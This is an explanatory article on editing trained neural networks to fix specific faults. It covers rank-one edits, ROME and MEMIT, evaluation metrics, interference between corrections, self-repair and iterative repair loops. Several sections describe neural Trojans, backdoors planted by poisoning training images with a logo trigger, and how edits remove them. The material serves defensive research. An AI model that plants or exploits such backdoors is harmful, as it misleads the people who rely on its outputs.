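# Static and iterative repair of trained models

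## What it means to repair a trained model

Model repair means changing the weights of a trained neural network to correct one specified fault while keeping the rest of its behaviour. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The network's neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The network takes in an image or a sentence as numbers and outputs a label or a next word. Even a small network has thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. Engineers don't write these weights by hand, so they can't correct a fault by finding a faulty line of code.

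An engineer can repair a trained model by training it again or by changing some of its weights directly, which is called an edit. The engineer can work out an edit once and apply it, or edit in rounds and measure the model again after each one. Editing in rounds takes more work. The reason to do it is that the first edit changes the model, so measurements taken before that edit may no longer hold.

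### Why edit instead of retraining

The usual reason to repair a model rather than retrain it is cost. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, note that retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive. Control is arguably the better reason. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that retraining may not remove the fault and may break answers that were right before. Their tool, Arachne, picks out suspect weights in the last layer and searches for better values. On a classifier of small photographs, it cut the most frequent type of mistake by 27.5% without additional training data.

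Retraining from scratch also starts from new random weights. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) warn in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* that the new model may therefore differ drastically from the old one and lose properties its owner wanted to keep. They compare repair to medical treatment, which should cure the illness and leave the healthy parts alone.

Data is also an indirect way to specify behaviour. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that associates cows with grass. The standard remedy is to collect pictures of cows on beaches and train the model further on them, but the model may still learn another unintended rule.

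Editing a model is not a substitute for training it well. Sohn and colleagues propose using their patches until proper retraining is possible, which seems as much as editing should aim for.

### Four faults

A neural Trojan is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data. To study one, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, blended a Firefox logo into 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They relabelled those images as a class of their choosing. The trained model classified 93.67% of ordinary test images correctly, but it put 99.94% of images carrying the logo into the chosen class. Testing the model only on ordinary images would not have revealed the Trojan.

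Spurious cues are features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data, so they can arise without an attacker. Yang and colleagues used a collection of skin photographs in which some of the harmless lesions have coloured patches beside them. Their model recognised harmless lesions 87.5% of the time when a patch was present and 61.5% of the time when it was not. A cue can also make a model give a wrong answer. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced a known weakness of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by sticking a piece of paper reading "iPod" to a household object, which the model then labelled an iPod.

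A language model learns from text collected up to some date, so some of what it learned becomes outdated when, for example, a government changes a policy or a company replaces its chief executive. Researchers often test repairs to outdated facts with invented ones, such as that Honda makes the iPad, because the unedited model is unlikely to give the new answer already.

Code goes out of date in the same way, but faster. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues, 2025) counts 834 interface changes between Android versions 34 and 35, and 104 between versions 1.9 and 2.0 of the numerical library NumPy. Models keep suggesting the old functions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues, who measured the use of deprecated functions, those whose maintainers advise against them, at 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. The models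 they tested included GPT-3.5, so the rate for current models may well differ.

Outdated code also may not have a single correct replacement. A repair could swap a deprecated function for its official successor, such as `torch.svd` for `torch.linalg.svd`. But in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) drew five completions for a piece of code that checks whether an object has reached its goal. One used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its successor, and three used other functions. Because always forcing the successor would crowd out those other plausible solutions, they prefer to suppress the old call without specifying its replacement.

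### A layer as a memory

Many edits of this kind descend from Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. They worked on image generators, and changed one so that trees grew out of its church towers. Their idea was to treat a layer as a memory. Call the list of numbers that enters the layer the key, k, and the list that leaves it the value, v. Leaving aside the non-linear steps, the layer's table of weights, W, turns one into the other by multiplication:

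v = Wk

In the generator, a key might stand for the top of a tower and its value for the shapes to draw there.

Suppose first that all the keys have length one and lie at right angles to each other. Then W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … returns every value without error, because the dot product of two different keys is zero, so the irrelevant terms vanish. (The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.) We can add a new pair without changing the values returned for the old keys, as long as the new key is at right angles to all of them. But a layer with n inputs has room for only n such keys. Beyond that, some keys overlap, and the best W is a compromise that minimizes the total squared error, the sum of ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖².

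Now the repair. One key, k\*, currently produces the wrong value and should produce v\*. The edited weights W' must satisfy W'k\* = v\* exactly and should otherwise keep the squared error on the old pairs as low as they can. This problem has an exact solution:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C = KKᵀ, where K is the table whose columns are the existing keys. C summarises which directions those keys use and how heavily, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The column Λ sets how far the output moves:

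Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator in the formula for Λ is the difference between the desired value and the layer's current output. Multiplying a column by a row gives a table whose rows are all multiples of the same row. Such a table has rank one, which is why the change is called a rank-one edit. When the layer includes non-linear steps, the formula for Λ no longer applies, so an optimiser searches for Λ while the direction C⁻¹k\* stays fixed.

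To repair a Trojan, Yang and colleagues take k\* from an image with the logo and v\* from the same image without it. The model already produces the right value on the clean image, so the edit only has to make it produce that value when the logo is present.

An edit meant for one key can also change the outputs for other keys. Let C be the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), so that C⁻¹k\* is just k\*. Let W be the identity too, with k\* = (1, 0) and a wanted value of (3, 0). The layer currently returns (1, 0), so Λ = (2, 0). After the edit, the output for any key moves by Λ times that key's first coordinate. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k\*, so its output does not change. The key (0.6, 0.8) points partly the same way as k\*, so its output moves by 0.6Λ, from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.8, 0.8).

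If the later layers turn this shift into a wrong answer, the edit has caused collateral damage, which is harm to behaviour that the edit was not meant to change.

C is there to limit such damage, and the same example shows how far it can. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) occurs so often that it dominates C. The direction C⁻¹k\* then approaches (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so the output for that common key stays almost unchanged. But the output for (0, 1) now moves by −0.75 times the gap v\* − Wk\*. In two dimensions, no edit can correct the output for k\* and leave both of the others unchanged. Real layers have many more dimensions, but C still shifts the disturbance towards inputs that were rare in the sample used to estimate it, so the formula will not protect an important input that the sample misses.

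Two methods that recur throughout the research apply this idea to facts in language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which uses causal tracing to find where to edit. Researchers scramble the subject's name with noise, then restore one internal state at a time to see which brings back the right answer. ROME then writes a single fact into one middle layer, with the subject as the key and its new property as the value. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, solves for thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers, recomputing the keys at each layer.

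### How to tell whether a repair worked

Edit success, or efficacy, is the share of edits after which the model gives the wanted answer. An edit passes the lenient test if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and the strict test if it becomes the most probable of all. Scores on the two tests can differ widely. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) found that one round of PMET, a relative of MEMIT, scored 57% on the lenient test and under 22% on the strict one when applied to the language model GPT-2 XL.

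Test conditions matter even more. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 38.5% on realistic questions, compared with roughly 96% in the usual tests. Those tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded and cut off its output at the correct length, neither of which a user can do.

A program can pass its tests by avoiding the changed function. Chhetri and colleagues count such workarounds separately. In one of their experiments, a fine-tuned model (one given a little further training) solved 40% of the problems within five attempts but used the changed function correctly in only 17%.

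Generalisation measures whether the repair holds when the question is reworded. If an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the model should give that answer however the question is phrased. Specificity is the share of related but untargeted answers that the edit leaves unchanged. After the Jordan edit, for example, the model should still answer that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. An edit can succeed perfectly on its target and still have poor specificity. When Meng, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on single invented facts, edit success reached 100%, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. ROME also reached 100% edit success, and its score on neighbouring facts was 75.4%.

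Specificity scores may be unreliable. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked a widely used set of test questions against the answers of an unedited Llama 3 model. Only about a third of the reference answers matched the model's, so a low score on these questions may reflect what the model didn't know before the edit. The other common test checks only whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one. It can overstate specificity because it misses a drift towards any third answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's full range of output probabilities before and after the edit, which comes closer to testing whether the model is unchanged.

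For classifiers the measures are simpler. Overall accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying a hidden trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Evaluating a Trojan repair requires both figures, because a model that answered at random would also have a low attack success rate. For a spurious cue, the useful measure is the difference between accuracy with the cue and accuracy without it, which was 26 percentage points for the skin lesions.

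Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts ordinary text, and it serves as a general check for damage to the model. A perplexity of 40 means the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing evenly among 40 options. Baghel and colleagues recorded a small rise in the perplexity of the model GPT-J, from 39.8 before editing to 42.2 after MEMIT had written 1,000 facts into it in one batch. A jump into the thousands is a sign of collapse, the general breakdown that can follow many edits.

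### One edit, several rounds, many faults

In a static repair, the engineer computes the location and size of the change once, on the unedited model. Writing one fact with ROME is a clear example. A single pass of MEMIT also counts, although it recomputes its keys between layers.

Iterative repair works on the same fault over several rounds and measures the model again after each one. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues use it on Trojans and spurious cues, in a loop that also limits how much accuracy the model can lose. Baghel and colleagues use it to edit facts, rerunning the whole procedure on the same batch.

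Sequential editing is a series of edits to one model, each for a different fault. Sohn and colleagues repaired a model for 20 misclassified images, one at a time, starting each repair from the model produced by the last successful one. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested sequential editing with 2,000 facts.

Iterative repair and sequential editing are easy to confuse because both work on a model that earlier edits have already changed. Iterative repair uses repeated rounds to close a single gap and can stop once it closes. In sequential editing, every new fault brings a new key and a new gap, so the series has no natural end. Results from one setting are therefore a poor guide to another, even when the method is the same. ROME succeeded on 99.8% of questions when Meng, Bau and colleagues tested it one fact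 at a time on GPT-2 XL, but on only 21% when Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used it to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J one after another. We can't predict the effect of a third round of repair on a single Trojan from either result.

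## Why a one-shot edit can fall short or be undone

A static repair can work well. Yang and colleagues used a static edit to repair a Trojaned CIFAR-10 model, which cut the attack success rate from 99.94% to 2.57%. Their iterative version cut it to 1.34%. They argue that static repair does not account for model shift, the change an edit causes in the model's internal workings, which makes earlier measurements out of date. But they did not measure this shift. Their static version always edits the final layer, while the iterative version picks a layer in each round, so the better result could come from the choice of layer rather than from the repetition.

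A single edit may fall short or be undone for four reasons. Engineers compute edits from a linear approximation, which doesn't exactly describe the rest of the model. Corrections that share weights interfere with each other. An edit can change which parts of the model matter, so that the chosen location is no longer the right one. Finally, other parts of the model may compensate for whatever the edit removed, or the model may fall back on another shortcut. The evidence is strongest for interference. There is also plenty of evidence for compensation, but almost none of it comes from actual repairs.

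### The linear approximation

The rank-one formula is exact at the layer it changes: after the edit, W'k\* equals v\*. But the engineer wants to change the model's final output, and there are usually more layers in between. The common way around this is to assume that the output changes in proportion to the edit. Yang and colleagues write the assumption as a first-order Taylor expansion. Let Δ be the gap between the model's predictions on the clean and the corrupted input, and let η be the size of the edit to layer l:

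Δ(η) = Δ(0) − ηG + o(η)

G is the rate at which the gap starts to close, and it differs from layer to layer. The term o(η) covers everything that becomes negligible as η approaches zero. But a repair needs a full-sized edit, and the formula doesn't bound o(η) at that size.

*Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects that a one-shot edit neglects in a language model. The paper repairs models that write code using outdated library functions by changing what selected neurons add to the model's running total. Every layer adds its output to this total, and the final total determines a score for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). After an edit, the later layers receive a different input and so produce different outputs. The edit also changes the size of the final total, and the model divides the total by a measure of that size. Finally, another wrong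 token may now score higher than the one the edit was meant to beat.

Dividing by the length can by itself halve the effect of an edit. Take a final total of (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the score be the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. To raise the score to 0.8, changing the 3 to 4 would be enough if the length stayed at 5. But (4, 4) has a length of about 5.66, so the score only reaches 0.71, about half the intended increase. A second round, computed from the new total, raises the first number to 4.53 and the score to 0.75. Further rounds bring the first number closer to 5.33, which gives a score of 0.8.

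Since real networks contain non-linear steps, this mechanism must operate to some degree, but how much harm it does is harder to establish. Gu and colleagues found that repairs of one model, OpenCoder-8B, did worst when the selected neurons needed the largest changes, typically 35% to 55% of the size of their original weights, as one would expect if large edits make the approximation less accurate. But edit size is at best a rough predictor of harm, since changes of 19% to 30% did no significant harm on another model, while a significant loss appeared at about 10% on a third.

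### Corrections that interfere

Suppose two outputs of a model each need to rise by 1. Because they share weights, a correction that raises either output by 1 also lowers the other by 0.6.

If an engineer computes the two corrections separately on the unedited model, each will have a size of 1. Each correction is right by itself, but together they raise each output by only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is 60% less than intended.

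Applying them in turn, and measuring in between, goes like this:

| Step | Correction | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to output 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 to output 2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.96 to output 1 | 1 | 0.424 |
| 4 | 0.576 to output 2 | 0.654 | 1 |

The second correction has to be larger, at 1.6, because it must also make up for the damage done by the first. It undoes 0.96 of the first, so output 1 is almost where it began if the engineer stops there. If the engineer continues, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.6, and nine more steps bring it below 0.01.

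Solving for both corrections at once avoids this. Call their sizes a and b:

a − 0.6b = 1

b − 0.6a = 1

The solution is a = b = 2.5. Each output rises by 2.5 and falls by 1.5, so one step meets both requirements. The totals of the alternating corrections also approach 2.5 each.

The joint solution makes each correction two and a half times as large as it would be alone. The more the corrections conflict, the larger they must be. With an interaction of 0.9 instead of 0.6, each would have to be ten times as large, and at exactly 1, no pair of corrections would work. A joint solution can therefore replace interference with approximation error, because larger edits take the model further from the point where the engineer measured it.

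In a language model, the size of the interaction between two token corrections depends on how much the tokens activate the same neurons and how much the change made for one token also shifts the relative scores of the right and wrong answers for the other. Gu and colleagues had to correct an average of 85 to 293 failing token positions per task, counted over four phrasings of the same request. When they corrected the positions one after another instead of jointly, the share of tasks solved fell by 34.2 percentage points. The loss was significant for every combination of model and programming language.

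This is the most direct evidence for any of the four mechanisms, because Gu and colleagues changed one component of a real repair and counted the failures. But it comes from long answers with many tokens to correct. A Trojan repair that rewrites a single key has far fewer corrections that could conflict.

Even a single correction can interfere with behaviour that was already correct. P-ClArC, a method for suppressing spurious cues, finds the direction that represents a cue in one layer's output and removes it from every input. It assumes that useful features lie at right angles to that direction. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, found strong correlations between the directions for cues and other features. In their example, a model recognises horses by the hurdles they jump over. Suppressing hurdles may also suppress stripes, which the model needs to tell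 a zebra from a horse.

When Yang and colleagues tried P-ClArC on a CIFAR-10 model with a spurious pattern in one class, it almost eliminated the difference in accuracy between images with and without the pattern, but accuracy on images without it fell from 94.4% to 16.9%. Bareeva and colleagues suggest suppressing a cue only when a detector finds it in the image, or when the model predicts a class that the cue affects. This leaves most inputs unaffected, but the repair is no longer a one-time edit because the detector has to run with the model.

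### Localisation that goes out of date

Engineers usually decide where to edit by computing attribution scores on the faulty model. An edit can invalidate those scores because it changes both the weights they depend on and the inputs to every later layer. In Yang and colleagues' method, the scores in each layer add up to the gap between the model's predictions for the clean and corrupted images. An edit that narrows this gap must therefore change the scores, although the same layer may still rank highest.

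Gu and colleagues measured how much one round of repair changes a ranking of neurons. They scored each neuron by multiplying how active it is by how strongly its output favours or opposes the right token over the wrong one, then summing over all the failing positions. They took the K highest-ranked neurons before the repair and again after one round, where K is the number of neurons the repair may change. The Jaccard overlap of the two lists is the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one, and the attribution shift is one minus this overlap.

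They did this for three code models on two sets of programming tasks, PyEvo (Python) and RustEvo (Rust). In each task, a library interface has changed, and a test program checks whether the model's code works with the new version. The table gives the average shift over 208 Python tasks and 236 Rust tasks.

| Model | PyEvo | RustEvo |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 0.13 | 0.17 |
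| OxCoder-9B | 0.10 | 0.12 |

One round of repair reduced the ranking's overlap with the ranking before repair by 10% to 17%. In individual tasks, the reduction ranged from 5% to 26%.

An average shift of 0.10 to 0.17 means that only roughly 5% to 9% of the top neurons dropped off the list. For example, two lists of 100 neurons with 91 in common contain 109 different neurons, so their overlap is about 0.83. Some of the change is also inherent in the measure, because the score depends on the weights that the repair changes.

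It is also unclear whether a shift of this size matters much. Even when newly computed, the ranking was only a rough guide. Gu and colleagues identified the neurons that would contribute most to a correction if every neuron in a layer were free to change, and the Jaccard overlap between those neurons and the top of the ranking was only 0.15 to 0.20. Their method also keeps the neurons chosen in the first round for all later rounds, yet it solved more tasks on average than the alternatives they tested. The shift is well measured for one kind of score, but a changed ranking does not by itself show that a repair will fail.

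### Compensation within the model

To find out what a part of a network does, researchers often delete it and see what changes, a method called ablation. They may replace the part's output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on other text. The model often does only slightly worse after ablation, even though losing an important part should make it do much worse.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model compensates for a deleted layer, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a given person plays. They deleted one layer at a time, either an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier words, or a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. For each deletion, they compared how much the layer had directly contributed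 to the score of the model's top answer with how much that score actually fell. When they deleted a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss.

DeepMind's researchers found two processes that compensate for a deleted layer. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did when attention layer 18 was deleted. This is the Hydra effect proper, named after the monster that grew new heads. In addition, some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the layer that promoted that answer was deleted. This second process accounted for more of the compensation when the deleted layer was deeper, and for almost all of it at layer 23 of 32. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, but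 DeepMind had trained this model without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair under more ordinary conditions, using general text instead of factual prompts, several families of models, and individual attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) instead of whole layers. They found it, but it was partial and very noisy. Removing the same head could eliminate most of its effect on one word and almost none on the next, and sometimes the model did better without it.

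The division by size that weakens an edit is also part of the explanation. Deleting a head tends to shrink the model's running total, and dividing by a smaller number boosts whatever remains. This offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as rough. They also traced the reduced opposition to small sets of neurons, which vary between prompts.

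They illustrate reduced opposition with two parts of a model. The first adds x to the score of an answer. The second, which responds to the first's output, subtracts 0.7x, leaving a net effect of 0.3x. Deleting the first part also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3x rather than x, and the model appears to have repaired 0.7x of the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. In their account, the opposition is already present in the intact model, and a deletion releases it rather than switching it on. They tested this idea on four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons, the core, that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then turned down the core's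 signal gradually instead of deleting it. They expressed the signal's strength as a dose λ, where +1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict.

A backup that switches on when the core fails should do nothing at first and then respond beyond some point. A standing opposition should change steadily with the dose:

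E = own + γλ

E is how much a later part contributes to the right verdict, "own" is the share of that contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the part works against the core, and its opposition weakens as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 later parts examined, 68 followed the line closely enough to pass the statistical tests, and of those, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the response range.

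This is good evidence for standing opposition in the task they studied. But they tested a single true-or-false question format, read at one position, and chose the 81 parts because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. The straight line also holds only for doses between −1 and +1. The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found important explained at most 4.5% of the response here, which suggests the mix of causes varies with the task. The way a later attention layer takes over in a Chinchilla model could still be a different phenomenon.

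The two readings lead to different advice about repair. Suppose a faulty part adds 1 to the score of a wrong answer and a later part subtracts 0.7. If the opposition is standing, meaning it was already there before the edit, the fault never contributed more than 0.3 overall. An engineer who removes the faulty part and sees the score drop by 0.3 has removed all of its effect, and expected a larger drop only from looking at its direct contribution. Measuring the part's total effect on the unedited model would have given the right figure beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues found that the weights alone help to predict which later parts respond most strongly. On this reading, an engineer can account for compensation by sizing a static repair properly, without using a loop.

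If a reserve part of the model takes over only after another part is deleted, measurements on the intact model may not reveal it. The engineer then has to edit, measure again, and perhaps edit the replacement as well, which is a good reason to repair iteratively.

McGrath and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda, and Ahmad and colleagues switched off working parts to see how a model computes its answers, not to remove a fault. A rank-one edit redirects a signal and leaves the rest of the layer in place, so it may cause less compensation than a deletion. Attack success fell to 2.57% after a static repair, which does not look as if the model restored 70% of its Trojan.

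### Relearning and other shortcuts

Self-repair of this kind takes place within a forward pass, the single computation that turns an input into an output, and changes no weights. Any test of the edited model therefore already includes its effects. Relearning, by contrast, can happen if someone trains the repaired model further, because training changes the weights again and may bring back the old fault or strengthen a different shortcut. A test run straight after the repair can't detect that.

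The best-known study of one shortcut giving way to another, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), is about training. It introduced UrbanCars, a set of images in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. Two spurious cues are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the type of car in 95% of the training images. A normally trained model was 97.6% accurate when the cues matched as often as in training. Its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when only the background didn't match the car, 11 when only the object didn't, and 69 when neither did.

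Li and colleagues then tried methods that neutralise a cue using labels. Given labels for the object only, one method that resamples the training images removed the model's dependence on the object, but the loss from an unusual background rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Given labels for both cues, the methods reduced both losses but lowered overall accuracy. Their own method, which trains a separate final layer for each cue and requires knowing only what the cues are, also reduced both losses. It kept the loss below 3 points for either cue alone and below 6 for both together, with 96.7% accuracy overall.

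The models in that study are old, and the effect was far weaker in natural photographs. Li and colleagues came closer to an edit by retraining only the final layer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue mostly increased reliance on others by a few percent, and by around 20% in some cases.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require the model to rely more on another cue. In his simplified linear model, the real feature and the cues each cast a weighted vote, and the answer is right if the total is positive. Suppose the real feature has weight 2, the background 2.5 and the object 1. For a car with the usual object and an unusual background, the total is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the model gets it right. Neutralising the object reduces the total to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The model now gets the car wrong, although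 the weight on the background hasn't changed, because the object's vote had been helping to offset the background's. For a car with both cues unusual, the total improves from −1.5 to −0.5. Individual groups can get worse in this way, but the accuracy of the worst group never falls.

Li and colleagues' results fit this quite well. The table turns their losses back into accuracies.

| Training | Only background unusual | Both cues unusual |
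|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.2% | 28.8% |
| Resampling, object labels only | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| DI, another method, object labels only | 58.1% | 58.4% |

Once the object no longer affects the prediction, accuracy should be equal for the two groups, and it nearly is. Accuracy for the worst group also improved in both cases. The apparent shift toward the background was at least partly a loss of useful information from the object. In simulations of his linear model, Alavi predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy, and his tests on deep image networks showed the same pattern. The theory doesn't rule out real relearning in networks that, unlike a linear model with fixed features, can develop new ones.

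If the explanation is right, editing alone can produce the whac-a-mole effect. For example, a rank-one edit that neutralises the coloured patches in skin photographs could expose a weakness to some other cue. An engineer would see this straight away by testing every combination of known cues, but could miss it by testing only the cue under repair. To detect relearning, the engineer would also need to repeat the tests each time somebody fine-tunes the repaired model.

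## A repair loop with a performance budget, step by step

Yang and colleagues presented their repair loop, dynamic rectifying, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Each round applies a rank-one edit to one layer of an image classifier.

The engineer needs the faulty model, a corrupted image, a clean version of the same image, and a set of ordinary labelled images. The engineer also sets two numbers. The performance budget, ε, is the largest loss of accuracy that the repair may cause. The target gap, δ, is how far apart the model's predictions for the clean and corrupted images may remain at the end. The loop then runs as follows:

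1. Stop if the gap is no larger than δ.
2. Score every layer and choose the one with the highest score.
3. Apply a rank-one edit to that layer.
4. Measure how much accuracy the edit cost on the ordinary images, and measure the gap again.
5. If the loss is within ε, keep the edited model and go back to step 1. Otherwise, discard the edit and return the last model kept.

### The pair of images

When Yang and colleagues planted a logo, they already had the clean image. For skin lesions they had to make one, by covering the coloured patches with skin from elsewhere. An engineer who uses this method therefore has to know what the fault is and be able to remove it from at least one image. The engineer does not need to mark the pixels responsible, because the edit covers the whole image. Santurkar and colleagues had already found that editing over the whole image worked better than editing only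 the changed region. They suspect that including the unchanged regions helps preserve the layer's other outputs.

Yang and colleagues argue that repairing a fault is easier than teaching a model something new. Their reason is that a Trojaned model saw both clean and triggered images during training, so the trigger's key is a weighted sum of the keys used to compute C. The key for an unfamiliar kind of image might not be such a sum, and then the edit could disturb other behaviour. Their argument is weakened by the fact that C has an inverse only if its keys span the whole space, in which case every possible key is a weighted sum of them, including the keys for unfamiliar images.

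### Scoring the layers

To score a layer, Yang and colleagues first estimate how much each of its features contributed to the difference between the two predictions. They adapt Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly, so it can miss an input's overall influence. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient along the straight path from a baseline to the actual input, then multiply by the distance. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average gradient is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the attributions add up to the change in the output, a property they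 call completeness.

For images the usual baseline is a black picture. Yang and colleagues use the corrupted image, x̃, so the attributions describe only what changes on the way to the clean image, x. If hᵢ is the value of feature i in some layer and f is the model's output, the attribution is

Mᵢ = (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x̃)) × (average of ∂f/∂hᵢ along the path from x̃ to x)

These attributions add up to f(x) − f(x̃) for the input pixels, but inside the network they do so only in special cases, such as when the features change in a straight line along the path. Yang and colleagues state that the sum holds in every layer, which would make attributions comparable across layers. As a counterexample, suppose an input goes from 0 to 1, a hidden feature is the square of the input, and the output is the square of that feature. The feature and the output both rise by 1, but the average gradient of the output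 with respect to the feature is 2/3, so the attribution is 2/3 rather than 1. The non-linear steps in a real network can cause the same kind of discrepancy.

The calculation is also coarse. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the path were usually enough, and advised checking that the attributions add up. To save time, Yang and colleagues use two, which in their printed formula are the halfway point and the clean image. If the output levels off before halfway, both gradients are zero and so is the attribution. Yang and colleagues write that two points maintain accuracy, but they do not compare them with a larger number.

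The next step combines the attributions with the direction of the edit, C⁻¹k\*:

M\* = M(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The layer's score is the size of this table, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since the table is a column times a row, its size is the length of M times the length of C⁻¹k\*. If M is (3, 4), which has length 5, and C⁻¹k\* has length 0.2, the score is 5 × 0.2 = 1. Yang and colleagues use the score as a proxy for G, the rate at which the gap starts to close.

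The score can depend on details that have no effect on what the model does. If an engineer doubles every output of one layer and halves the weights of the next, the network still computes the same function. But the keys entering the second layer are now twice as large, which makes C four times as large and C⁻¹k\* half as long. The second layer's score halves, and another layer may then score higher. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, and this score fails that requirement. Anyone rebuilding the method also has to choose between two formulas, because the supplement multiplies the attributions by C to the power −½ instead.

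Despite these problems, the score seems to work. Yang and colleagues edited each layer of a model separately, ranked the results, and checked where the best layer fell in the score's ranking.

| Network | Models | Layers per model | Best layer scored highest | Best layer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% |

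These percentages correspond to nine correct first choices out of twelve, where random choices would get about one right. Twelve models is a small sample, but the difference is large. The test covers only the first choice. Yang and colleagues report no test of later rounds, in which the score has to identify the best layer of a model that has already been edited.

### Editing, measuring and deciding

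Once the engineer has chosen a layer, an optimiser adjusts the rank-one edit for a fixed number of passes. Yang and colleagues don't give that number.

They then take two measurements. If ζ is the accuracy measure, f the latest accepted model and f\* the newly edited one, the loss of performance is

ε\* = average of ζ(f) − ζ(f\*) over the ordinary images

and the remaining gap is

δ\* = f\*(x) − f\*(x̃)

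If f in the gap formula is the score for the right class, the gap is negative from the start, because a spurious cue makes the model more confident of that class. The loop would then end before the first edit, so Yang and colleagues presumably mean the size of the difference. They also give the target gap as a difference in accuracy, although accuracy on one image can only be 0% or 100%. They may have measured the gap over many images, or used the model's confidence instead.

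If the loss is within the budget, the engineer keeps the edited model. The first edit that exceeds the budget ends the whole repair. The algorithm does not try a smaller edit or the layer with the next-highest score, so it may stop while an improvement with a smaller performance loss is still available.

The number of rounds is usually smaller than the number of layers, as Yang, Akhtar and colleagues note in *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*, an earlier version of the paper. A ResNet-18 with eight editable layers would therefore usually need at most seven rounds.

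### Settings and results

Yang and colleagues used these settings:

| Fault | Performance budget | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | 3% | 0.1% |
| Spurious cue in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | 7% | 1% |
| Coloured patches in skin photographs | 5% | 1% |

They don't explain why a spurious cue should have more than twice the budget of a Trojan.

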